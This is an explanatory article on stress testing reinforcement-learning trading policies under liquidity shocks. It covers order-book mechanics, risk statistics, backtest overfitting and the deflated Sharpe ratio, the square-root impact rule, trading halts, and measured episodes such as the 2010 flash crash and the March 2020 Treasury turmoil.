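# Stress testing learned trading policies under liquidity shocks

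## Trading policies, liquidity, and what backtest returns leave out

A trading policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes in a market to the orders it places. Traders have long written such rules by hand, but many now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated market, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Stress testing a learned policy means running it under market conditions worse than those it learned in and measuring how its results change, before it handles real money.

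Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell, how fast, and at what cost relative to the current price. In most large markets it is plentiful on most days. A liquidity shock is a sudden fall in liquidity, and a policy that has only traded when liquidity was plentiful may keep placing the same orders at many times the cost. Developers usually judge a policy by a backtest, a simulation of how it would have traded on past data. A backtest can look excellent while containing almost no information about days with liquidity shocks.

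### How a policy learns to trade

Reinforcement learning breaks a trading problem into a state, an action, a reward and an episode. The state is everything the agent observes at one moment, such as prices, standing orders, its own position and the time left. The action is the order it places. The reward is a number that arrives after the action, normally some version of profit. An episode is one complete run, after which the simulator starts again. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the standard objective:

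$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training episodes, so a market condition has no weight if it never occurs in those episodes and very little if it occurs on one day in a thousand.

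*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on learned portfolios, prints a minimal trading simulator for a single asset. The state is a row of market features for the day, plus the agent's position and its cash as a fraction of starting capital. The action sets the new position to short, flat or long. The program then charges a trading cost, moves forward one day, and gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the new account value divided by the old one. The rewards over an episode therefore sum to the logarithm of total growth. A decision at one day's close earns the next day's return, so the agent cannot profit from prices it could not yet have known.

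Real trading tasks have the same parts, with more detail in each. One example is selling a large position, which traders call execution. *RL-Exec* (Duflot and Robineau, 2025) trains an agent to sell bitcoin for dollars within 30, 60 or 120 minutes, and each such window is one episode. The state contains the twenty best prices on each side of the market, the quantities on offer at those prices, some indicators computed from these, and the time and bitcoin left. The action is the fraction of the remaining bitcoin to sell now, from zero up to a cap. The reward compares what the sales bring in, after costs, with a reference price, and includes a mild penalty for bitcoin still unsold at the end.

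In portfolio allocation, the agent divides its capital among many assets and adjusts the split at intervals. Aldridge and colleagues describe an early system, built by Jiang, Xu and Liang in 2017, that mapped price histories directly to portfolio weights. It also stored the previous weights, because changing them costs money. The usual reward is the portfolio's return after those costs. Some designers divide the return by recent volatility, the size of typical price swings, so that the agent learns to hold less when prices swing more. That adjustment has no term for liquidity, which often falls when volatility rises.

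A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. The simulator in *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) lets the agent place and cancel orders at intervals while it accumulates cash and inventory (the position it holds). The agent's reward normally combines trading profit with the change in the inventory's value, and designers often add a penalty for holding too much inventory.

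A shock hurts these agents in different ways. The seller cannot wait past its deadline. The portfolio agent could often skip a day's trading, if it has learned that skipping is worthwhile. The market maker may buy from everyone who wants to sell and then find no buyers.

### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and it stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. Bids are offers to buy, and asks are offers to sell. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives this example for one stock, with prices in dollars and sizes in shares.

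| Bid size | Bid price | Ask price | Ask size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 585.33 | 585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | 585.32 | 585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | 585.10 | 586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | 585.05 | 586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | 585.01 | 586.95 | 50 |

The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 61 cents. The mid price is halfway between them, at 585.635. Traders usually quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of one percent, and this one is about 10.4 basis points of the mid price. Depth is the quantity waiting at or near the best prices. Here it is 18 shares at the best bid, 491 across the five bid levels, and 950 across the asks.

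Suppose an agent sells 200 shares with a market order. The exchange fills the order from the highest bid down, selling 18 shares at 585.33, 18 at 585.32, 150 at 585.10, 5 at 585.05 and the last 9 at 585.01. The average price is 585.135, which is 50 cents or 8.5 basis points below the mid price. Half the spread accounts for 5.2 of those basis points, and selling below the best bid accounts for the other 3.3. The sale also lowers the best bid to 585.01, which lowers the mid price by 16 cents. Price movement caused by one's own trading is called market impact, and how long it lasts depends on what other traders do next. An order for 500 shares would have used up all the visible bids and left nine shares unsold.

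An agent that can wait can place a limit order instead. An order to sell at 585.94 joins the queue behind the 200 shares already offered at that price, because exchanges rank orders by price and then by time of arrival. It trades only after buyers take those 200 shares or their owners cancel. The fill probability is the chance that the order executes within a given time. If such an order executes in 30 of 100 comparable minutes, its one-minute fill probability is 30%.

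A market maker's income depends on these fills. Buying at 585.33 and selling at 585.94 earns 61 cents a share if both orders execute. If only the purchase executes and the price then falls by a dollar, the market maker loses more on the shares it holds than the two trades would have earned.

### Sharpe ratio, drawdown and CVaR

A total return doesn't show how much the account's value fluctuated along the way, so evaluators report other statistics too. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Analysts annualize a ratio based on daily returns by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak in the account's value to a later low. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over a stated share of the outcomes, counted from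 the worst, such as the worst 10%.

A hypothetical policy has daily returns of 12, 5, −8, 10, 3, −40, 6, 9, −2 and 15 basis points over ten days. With the risk-free rate at zero, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 15.9, which gives an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.0. The maximum drawdown is 40, all of it on the sixth day. CVaR at the 10% level is the worst day's return, −40, and at the 20% level it is the average of the two worst, −24.

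Without the sixth day, the annualised Sharpe ratio of the remaining nine is about 12, and the maximum drawdown falls to 8. Nine days of returns are too few to annualise, but longer records err in the same direction if the data stop before the bad day, even when no one has been dishonest.

### A held-out month that ends too early

To guard against misleadingly good backtest results, developers usually run a held-out test, training the policy on one period and evaluating it on a later one. RL-Exec shows that even a careful held-out test can cover little.

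Duflot and Robineau trained on January 2020 and tested on February 2020. They kept the input scaling fixed at its January values so that nothing from February could leak into the policy. On each of 27 test days, they ran the agent from ten starting times and averaged the results into one daily score, because overlapping runs on the same day are not independent. They compared the agent with two simple baseline strategies, run at the same moments under the same costs. The first, TWAP (time-weighted average price), sells an equal amount at every step, and the second sells more when the order book has more bids.

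Over 120-minute windows, the agent beat TWAP by an average of 22.96 basis points (95% confidence interval 18.04 to 28.35) and came out ahead on 96% of days. Its lead was 7.59 basis points at 60 minutes and 2.25 at 30 minutes. The other baseline did about as badly as TWAP. Duflot and Robineau also halved and doubled the time that price impact takes to fade, and varied the size of the impact. The agent stayed ahead, and its lead was statistically significant at the two longer deadlines.

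Bitcoin was relatively calm at the end of February, but on 12 March, less than two weeks after the test data end, it lost more than a third of its value in a day. The test data include no comparable fall. Duflot and Robineau list stress periods among the conditions to which their result may not extend, and they leave stress tests to later work.

The p-value for the 120-minute result is around one in a hundred million, which is strong evidence about days like those in February 2020. More such days would strengthen that evidence but add nothing about March. There is also some reason to worry about this particular policy in a crash. Its lead grew with the length of the window, which Duflot and Robineau connect with greater freedom in timing its sales. An agent that waits for a better moment holds bitcoin while it waits. Waiting helped in February, but in a market that keeps falling while bids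 disappear, it could leave the agent with more to sell at worse prices, and the agent's reward includes only a mild penalty for not finishing on time. Finding out whether it would have behaved that way in March requires a run under March-like conditions.

### Replay on recorded data

Anyone building a backtest must also decide how the market responds to the agent's trades. Historical replay, which Balch and colleagues describe as by far the most prevalent way to test a strategy, assumes no response. It runs the policy on recorded market data that does not change in response to the agent's orders.

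A crude replay fills the agent's orders at the mid price or the last recorded price. On the example book, that would credit the seller of 200 shares with 585.635 a share when the sale would have brought 585.135, an error of 8.5 basis points on one order. A finer replay rebuilds the order book. Balch and colleagues did this with 86,615 recorded messages from one hour of trading. One component resubmitted the messages at their original times, and a simulated exchange matched them against the test agent's orders, so a sell order too large for the best bid would fill partly at lower prices.

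Replay still leaves out how other traders would react. After the sale of 200 shares, real traders would notice that the best bid had dropped to 585.01. Some might withdraw their own bids, and others might buy at the lower price. In replay, the recorded orders keep arriving as if the sale had never happened. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), which trains agents on such recordings, acknowledges that this amounts to assuming negligible price impact. The paper also leaves out trading fees, although the venue's published rules include them.

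*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* justifies replay by assuming that small orders do not change later order flow too dramatically. This is reasonable for a small agent on an ordinary day, but whether an order is small depends on the depth of the book. In the example book, an order for ten shares takes 5% of the 200 available at the best ask. If only ten shares were available there, the same order would take the whole level, and other traders would be able to see it. The assumption is therefore weakest during a liquidity shock, when the developer most needs it to hold.

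The problem is worse for a learned policy than for a fixed rule. Balch and colleagues point out that a policy trained in replay may learn to exploit price patterns that would not exist in a market that responded to its trades. For example, if the recording contains many dips that reverse within a minute, the agent can learn to buy heavily into each one, because the recorded price recovers however much the agent buys.

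Duflot and Robineau partly fix this by modelling the agent's own price impact. Their simulator replays the recorded order books but lowers the price the agent receives in proportion to a concave function of its order size, and this effect decays over the following steps. The other traders' actions are still replayed from the recording, so no market maker withdraws in response to the agent's selling. Other simulators include traders who do respond, but it is somewhat uncertain how realistic those traders are.

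### Costs held constant

Many backtests replace all of this detail with a single number. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) identifies a common simplification, a fixed charge of 10 basis points that does not grow with trade size or volatility. When the paper replaced this flat fee with a cost that depends on trade size, the ranking of the learning algorithms changed. A developer who picks an algorithm under flat fees may therefore pick the wrong one. The toy simulator in *AlphaZeroBeta* looks up its cost rate by date, but on any given date the rate is the same for trades of all sizes.

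Assuming constant trading costs can hide the effect of a few expensive days. Consider a hypothetical policy that earns 6 basis points a day before costs and pays 4 in costs. It nets 2 a day, or 500 over a year of 250 trading days, ignoring compounding. If costs rise to 40 on ten of those days and the policy keeps trading as before, it loses 34 on each of them, or 340 in total. The other 240 days still bring in 480, so the year nets 140. Fourteen such days would wipe out the profit.

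Using the true average cost corrects the backtest's annual total but hides the days on which the policy should have stopped trading. The average over that year is 5.44 basis points a day, and charging it every day gives the correct total profit of 140 basis points. But every day then shows a profit of 0.56, so an agent trained on this backtest has no reason to learn to stop. With the real costs, stopping on the ten expensive days raises the year's profit from 140 to 480 basis points.

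Assuming a constant cost distorts the risk statistics as well as the return. The worst 10% of days average a gain of 0.56 with the constant cost, but a loss of 12.4 with the real costs. If the ten bad days come in a row, the drawdown is 340. The example favors the policy, because it keeps gross profit at 6 basis points even on the days when trading costs ten times as much.

### The best of many trials

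Developers usually train several versions of a policy with different network sizes, reward penalties and random seeds (the starting numbers that make each training run come out differently), then keep the one with the best backtest. That version's backtest score reflects both skill and luck, and the share due to luck grows with the number of versions tried.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) generated 1,000 daily prices from a random walk, in which past price changes contain no information about future ones, so no trading rule could have real skill. They then tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the stop-loss level, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test, applied as if this were the only version tried,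 gave a less than 1% chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

One way to check for backtest overfitting is to estimate its probability, defined as the chance that the version with the best result in the data used for selection ranks below the median of all versions in data not used for selection. The estimate requires only the daily profit record of every version tried.

1. Cut the records into an even number of equal blocks of time.
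2. Choose half of the blocks, find the version that did best on them, and note how it ranks among all the versions on the other half.
3. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. With sixteen blocks there are nearly 13,000 choices.
4. Report the share of choices in which the winner fell below the median.

For the random walk, the probability of overfitting was 55%, so picking the winner was no better than picking at random. When Bailey and colleagues added a monthly pattern to the prices, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than before, but the probability of overfitting dropped to 13%. They describe the customary approach as rejecting anything above 5%, which would rule out even the version selected with the added pattern.

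Testing on a held-out period does not remove the problem. Bailey and colleagues observe that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in that period and may unintentionally let that knowledge influence the design. A developer who tries fifty policies on the held-out month and reports the best is using that month to select the policy, and the reported result does not account for the number of policies tried.

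The deflated Sharpe ratio has one. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, set out to correct a reported Sharpe ratio both for selection among many trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation starts from a hurdle, $SR_0$, which is the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to show by luck:

$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

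$V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, $c$ is a mathematical constant of about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The deflated ratio then measures how far the observed ratio $SR$ clears the hurdle:

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of returns. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when returns far from the mean tend to be losses, and the kurtosis $g_4$ is higher when extreme days are more frequent (it is 3 for a normal distribution). All ratios here are daily, not annualized.

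*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a post that implements the formula in code, works through the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5, chosen as the best of 100 trials and backtested over 1,250 days. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, and the annualised variance across trials is 0.5. The daily Sharpe ratio is 2.5 divided by the square root of 252, or 0.157. The bracket in the hurdle formula comes to 2.53 for 100 trials. Multiplying it by the daily standard deviation across trials, 0.0445, gives a hurdle of 0.113, or 1.79 a year, so luck alone would be expected to produce 1.79 of the 2.5. The numerator of the second formula is 0.0448 times the square root of 1,249, or 1.58, and the denominator is 1.24. Their quotient is 1.28, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90. If there had been only one trial, the hurdle would have been zero and the same record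 would have scored above 0.9999.

The 0.90 means that if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were exactly at the hurdle, a result at least this good would turn up about one time in ten. The post overstates this as a 90% chance that the strategy makes money. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list confusing these two quantities among five common errors in using the statistic.

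The hurdle rises quickly when data are short. With one year of daily returns, the best of 100 worthless strategies shows an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. With five years, the best of 45 shows a ratio of about 1, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues give 45 as the most variations anyone should try on that much data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 test days and logged 545 trials, which put its hurdle at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and none of its strategies came near that. Some practitioners halve any reported Sharpe ratio instead of calculating a hurdle, but *Backtesting* calls this only a rule of thumb, and halving ignores how many versions the developer tried.

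All of this depends on an honest count of trials, which is easy to get wrong for a learned policy. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes $N$ from a log of every distinct strategy its search evaluated, including each round of refinement, rather than from the author's memory. By that standard, a checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved partway through training) counts as a trial if someone backtested it before deciding which copy to keep. The formula also treats trials as independent, but fifty seeds of one design are not independent, so counting them all tends to set the hurdle too high. For the probability of backtest overfitting, by contrast, Bailey and colleagues say the comparison should include only the end result of each guided search, without the intermediate steps, and they warn that hiding finished trials makes the estimate too low.

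A policy can pass both checks and still fail in a shock. Bailey and colleagues state that their procedure does not establish whether a backtest is correct, so it would not detect wrong transaction costs. They also state that it accounts for a break in market behaviour only if the break lies inside the data. Similarly, the deflated Sharpe ratio penalises rare large losses only if the record contains some. A market maker's record from a calm year may contain none, and its returns may look normally distributed. In the worked example, normally distributed returns would have raised the strategy's score from 0.90 to 0.94, with everything else the same.

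### The four parts of a stress test

A stress test supplies the missing conditions deliberately. It consists of a policy, a scenario set, a market model and a score. The policy is the trained rule, frozen, exactly as it would trade. A scenario is one full setting of market conditions, or one path of them over time, and the scenario set is all the scenarios the test admits. The market model determines what happens when the policy's orders meet a scenario: which orders fill, at what cost, and what prices and depth come next. Writing $J_M(\pi,s)$ for the result of policy $\pi$ in scenario $s$ under market model $M$, the stress score is one number that summarises these results over the set $S$. A strict choice is the worst of them:

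$$\text{score}=\min_{s\in S}J_M(\pi,s)$$

CVaR, which averages over the worst share of scenarios, is less sensitive to a single extreme one.

The cost example above is about the smallest possible stress test. Its policy trades every day. Its scenario set contains two years, one with costs of 4 basis points throughout and one in which costs rise to 40 on ten days. Its market model subtracts the cost and changes nothing else. The score is the worse of the two annual results, which is 140. If the policy stopped trading whenever costs reached 40, the score would be 480. With the original policy and a market model that also removes the gross profit on the ten expensive days, the score would be 80.

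## Turning a liquidity shock into test settings

The smallest stress test above changes one number, the trading cost, but a real liquidity shock changes several, and seldom in the same proportions as the previous shock. To simulate "liquidity dries up", the tester has to choose values for settings like these.

| Setting | How to measure it | Policies it hurts most | Usual change when volatility rises |
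|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Best ask minus best bid, sampled through the day | Any policy that uses market orders | Widens |
| Depth | Quantity at the best prices and at fixed distances from them | Sellers and portfolio agents with large orders | Falls |
| Recovery speed | Time until half of the depth removed by a trade returns | Sellers that split an order into pieces | Slows |
| Fill probability | Share of comparable limit orders that execute in a set time, counted separately for buys and sells | Market makers and patient sellers | Rises on one side, falls on the other |
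| Order arrivals | Market orders per second, counted separately for buys and sells | Market makers | Rise, and become one-sided |
| Impact coefficient | Price change per unit of net buying or selling | Policies with large orders | Rises |
| Delay | Time from observing the market to the order reaching the exchange | Market makers | Lengthens if message traffic overloads systems |
| Trading halts | Frequency, length, and price gap at reopening | Sellers with deadlines, and anyone holding inventory | Become more frequent |

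### Measuring the settings

A daily average hides how much the spread varies within the day. *What Do Quoted Spreads Tell Us About Machine Trading* (2020), a Federal Reserve note on the Treasury and currency markets of March 2020, found that spreads varied more than usual, from as narrow as on a typical day to far above normal. According to the note, this suggests that traders had become slower to refill the order book. A simulator that holds the spread at the day's average never exposes the policy to the worst moments, so testers also need the spread's high percentiles and how long it stays wide.

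Depth needs to be measured at several distances from the current price. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports that on the day of the crash, orders within about 10 basis points of the price of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, stayed stable through the morning and most of the afternoon. The spread stayed tight even while the price was falling fast. Over the same day, total buy orders in the book fell from about 100,000 contracts to about 1,000. For most of that decline, a policy that observed only the best few price levels would have received nearly normal market data.

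Recovery speed matters to any policy that trades more than once. Suppose the bids near the best price normally total 1,000 shares, and an agent sells 500 shares every minute. If half of the missing depth returns every 30 seconds, the agent always finds at least 833 shares. If the half-life is five minutes, its second order leaves only 65 shares, and its third finds 186. Prices also recover gradually. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which used Tokyo data that identify individual traders, found that the impact of each small order fades with the inverse square root of time. At that rate, the impact after four minutes is still half what it was after one.

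Fill probability and order arrivals go together, because a limit order fills only when someone trades against it. If such trades arrive at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the chance of a fill within time $t$ is

$$P(\text{fill})=1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

A market maker's buy and sell orders might each normally have a 30% chance of filling within a minute. In a sell-off, market sells might arrive twice as often and market buys half as often. The chance of a fill then rises to 51% for its buy order and drops to 16% for its sell order. If it keeps a one-unit order on each side for half an hour, renewing both every minute, it gains about ten units on average while the price falls. The two fill rates average 34%, close to the normal 30%, so a test that sets only an overall fill rate would miss this inventory buildup.

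In a post for the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Fleming and Ruela (2020) measured impact by estimating how far Treasury prices moved per $100 million of net order flow, meaning trades started by buyers minus trades started by sellers. *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth*, by CME Group, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, instead counts how many different prices trade within a second and compares that count with the number of contracts traded. Around the market's opening in the week of 17 March 2025, prices spanned about 2.1 basis points in a second with $59 million of trading. Three weeks later, after the United States announced new tariffs, they spanned 5.4 basis points at the same volume.

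Volatility costs a market maker money when its quotes are out of date. At a daily volatility of 2%, a share price moves by about 1.3 basis points in a typical second of a 6.5-hour trading day, so a market maker whose quotes are one second old risks trading at a price that is wrong by about that much. If volatility doubles and the delay grows to four seconds, the typical error is 5.2 basis points, which could exceed what the market maker earns from the spread.

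All of these changes have to affect what the policy observes as well as how its orders execute. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, model a market maker that observes rolling windows of recent inventory, prices, order flow and liquidity, then chooses how far from the mid price to quote and how much to offer. If the tester cuts this agent's fills but leaves normal liquidity readings in its windows, the agent has no chance to react, and the test will understate its performance. The test will overstate performance if the windows update instantly when real data would arrive late.

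Volatility is the natural setting to tie the others to. Fleming and Ruela describe how market makers respond to volatility by widening spreads and posting less depth, which raises price impact. Thin markets in turn make prices more volatile.

### The square-root rule

An order book gives the immediate cost of a small order, but a large order takes hours or days, and most of the orders that will eventually trade against it are not yet in the book. For such orders, practitioners use a rule of thumb called the square-root rule:

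$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

$I$ is the price impact as a fraction of the price, $\sigma$ is daily volatility, $Q$ is the order size, $V$ is the market's daily trading volume, and $Y$ is a constant often set to 1.

Suppose a fund sells one million shares at $50 in a stock that trades ten million shares a day with a volatility of 2%. The order is a tenth of daily volume, and the square root of 0.1 is 0.316. Multiplying by 2% gives an impact of 0.63%, or $316,000 on the $50 million order. If volume halves and volatility doubles, the order becomes a fifth of daily volume, and the impact rises to 4% times 0.447, which is 1.79%, or $894,000, about 2.8 times the cost before the shock.

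The rule estimates how far the price moves between the start and end of the order, but the first pieces sell before most of that move has happened. If the seller trades at a steady pace and the price follows the square-root curve, the average cost is two-thirds of the final move, or 0.42% in calm conditions. Charging the full move is simpler and makes the test somewhat stricter.

The evidence for the shape of the rule is strong. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They grouped each trader's consecutive orders in the same direction into one large order and estimated the exponent on order size for each liquid stock. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated prices in which the exponent was exactly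 one half, the same method gave an average of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.062. The small differences between stocks are therefore mostly sampling error.

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, but the estimate comes from about a thousand reconstructed orders and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66.

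The constant is much less certain than the exponent. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across individual traders. Vasaikar estimated 0.69, but the Apple data don't include trader identities, so his method can merge several traders' orders into one. Correcting for this halves the constant to 0.34. In the example above, constants from 0.34 to 1.50 give calm-market costs from about $108,000 to $474,000. That range is wider than the effect of the shock, so a tester should estimate the constant from the policy's own trades if possible, and use the same value when comparing calm and stressed conditions.

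CME Group tested the rule, with the constant set to 1 and an added spread cost, over six weeks in March and April 2025. In the calm first week, the predicted and measured costs were both 0.014%. In the week of 7 April, when volatility peaked, the predicted cost was 0.038% and the measured cost was 0.048%, about a quarter higher. This is decent for a formula with so few inputs, but six weeks is a small sample, as the paper acknowledges, and the error was largest in the only week of extreme volatility.

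### Why the rule can mislead in a crash

The rule measures liquidity by daily volume, but in a crash volume often rises while depth collapses. On 7 April 2025, E-mini volume was 99% above its first-quarter average, while depth was 68% below the previous week's level. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* reports an even larger fall in depth, measured by orders within ten price levels of the market.

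Putting crash-day volume into the formula makes trading look cheaper. In the million-share example, doubling both volatility and volume gives an impact of 0.89%, or $447,000. That is half the cost in the scenario where volume halves, although a market with doubled volume and vanishing depth may well be harder to trade in.

CME Group argues that depth is misleading too. Traders may replace orders faster as existing ones fill, so a thin book can still absorb a lot of trading. The cost figures partly support this. Trading the same $59 million cost 2.6 times as much at the April opening as in mid-March, a smaller increase than the drop in displayed depth would suggest. But the exchange has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its argument depends on traders continuing to refill the book.

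On 6 May 2010, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an edited summary of the US regulators' joint report, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and hold small positions briefly, bought some of these contracts and began trading them with one another. During one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The extra volume made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier program by the same company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

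The order was small relative to trading volume but large relative to the buy orders left in the book. CME Group (2010) put it at 1.3% of the day's contracts and less than 9% of those traded while it ran. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or 45 a second, and at the low point the entire book held fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders. Without new buyers, selling at that pace would have used them all in 23 seconds.

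*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) compared the square-root rule with five historical price falls. The rule predicted a fall of 0.13% in 2010, when the actual fall was 5.12%, and a fall of 1.10% in the 1987 crash, when the actual fall was 32%. It also underestimated the other three falls.

These comparisons overstate the rule's error because other people were selling too. On 6 May, sellers other than high-frequency traders and intermediaries sold more than 80,000 contracts net during those 13 minutes, over twice what the program sold, so the 5.12% fall does not measure one order's impact. But the rule has no term for speed, which Kyle and Obizhaeva regard as a likely reason the fall was so large. Their own model, in which impact grows in proportion to order size, predicted 0.61% for an order executed at a normal pace. The 2010 order was executed about fifteen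 times faster. If temporary impact rises in proportion to speed, the prediction becomes roughly 9%, which is too large. The true effect of speed probably lies between these two estimates, but they are too far apart to narrow it down much.

The Tokyo evidence does not settle the question either. Each of Sato and Kanazawa's estimates is an average over more than 100,000 orders, nearly all of them placed on ordinary days. Orders placed during a few minutes of a crash could follow a quite different rule without changing the average much.

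In a stress test, it helps to separate the policy's own price impact from the price fall caused by everyone else. The square-root rule can estimate the first, using stressed volatility but pre-shock volume or lower, and the scenario sets the second. The simulator should also calculate the cost of filling each order from the bids that remain in the book, as in the earlier 200-share example, and charge that cost or the square-root estimate, whichever is larger.

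### Trading halts and price bands

During the 2010 crash, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to recover shortly afterwards. Individual stocks had no comparable protection across all US exchanges. Some traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because market orders executed against placeholder quotes that market makers never expected to be filled.

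Regulators first responded with a pilot rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five. The later Limit Up-Limit Down rule prevents trades outside a moving price band around each stock's recent average price. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's primary exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The band's width depends on the stock, its price and the time of day, so the tester should look up the values for the simulated stock and date.

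A seller with a 30-minute deadline loses a sixth of that time to a five-minute pause. If the pause begins with ten minutes left, the seller has to sell the rest at twice the planned rate. A market maker cannot reduce its inventory during the pause, and trading may resume at a very different price. At a daily volatility of 4%, the typical price move over five minutes is 0.45%, even without the bad news that may have caused the pause. A simulator that reopens the market at the last traded price therefore understates the risk.

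The simulator also needs a rule for cancelled trades. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. A policy that bought shares at a penny would have lost its profit, and if it had already resold the shares, it would have owed shares it did not have.

### Measured episodes

A tester can choose stressed values from past market behavior. Four episodes are useful, and their records vary a lot in quality.

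| Episode | Measured change in liquidity | Time course |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 6 May 2010 | Buy orders fell below 1% of the morning's total, with spreads still tight during the fall | Price fell 5% in under five minutes and recovered within about 15 |
| 30-year US Treasury, March 2020 | Spread over 6 times normal, depth 38% of normal, impact 5 to 6 times normal | Worst from 9 to 24 March |
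| 10-year US Treasury, March 2020 | Spread twice normal, depth 10% of normal, impact 5 to 6 times normal | Worst from 9 to 24 March |
| Crypto futures on Hyperliquid, October 2025 | Lowest total depth 32% of the median over 26 days | Outstanding contracts fell 38% in value within hours |

On the day of the 2010 shock, the value of buy orders fell from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., before the large sale began, and to $58 million at the low. SPY, a large exchange-traded fund on the same index, still had about a quarter of its morning depth at the low. Depth took longer to recover than prices. VIX and More (2010), a blog, used a chart in the official report to estimate that a fund of smaller companies' shares had regained only about 60% of its normal depth by the close, more than an hour after the low. A scenario based on this day should return prices to normal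 well before it returns depth.

In March 2020, investors sold US government bonds to dealers on a very large scale. According to the Federal Reserve (2020), dealers absorbed the bonds until they ran into limits on how much more they could buy. Fleming and Ruela measured the effects in the main electronic market between dealers, comparing them with averages since the 2007–09 financial crisis. The 30-year bond's spread rose from just over 1/32 of a point on 28 February to more than 5/32 between 11 and 13 March, and was back to 2/32 by the end of the month. Depth fell much further in the 10-year note than in the 30-year bond, but the note's spread widened much less. Fleming and Ruela think their figures may understate the problem, because older bonds, which trade elsewhere, reportedly fared worse.

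A scenario built from the monthly average spread would leave out most of the shock. On 16 March, the 30-year bond's closing spread was roughly three times its average for the month, according to figures from the trading platform Tradeweb.

August 2024 is harder to use because the public data lack spread and depth. Traders who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets sold those assets quickly, and the selling spread to crypto markets. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) includes this among seven episodes in bitcoin futures, using public data from the exchange Binance on outstanding contracts and on the balance of aggressive buying and selling. Those data show when the selling happened and in which direction, but not how spread or depth changed. Binance has also stopped publishing individual liquidations, which are forced sales of positions whose collateral no longer covers the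 losses. Reusing the spread and depth from March 2020 would only repeat the Treasury scenario, so a tester needs recorded order books from August 2024, either its own or bought from a data vendor.

The October 2025 crypto liquidations have better data. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates their onset to 20:50 on 10 October, the minute that ended the steepest one-hour fall. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that the value of outstanding contracts on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, fell from $9.8 billion to $6.1 billion within hours. The paper collected order books for 184 contracts every five minutes from 9 October to 3 November. The median bid depth within 1% of the price was $420,000, while the mean was $5.47 million, because a few popular contracts had most of the depth. A policy that trades the smaller contracts needs separate test settings with much lower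 depth.

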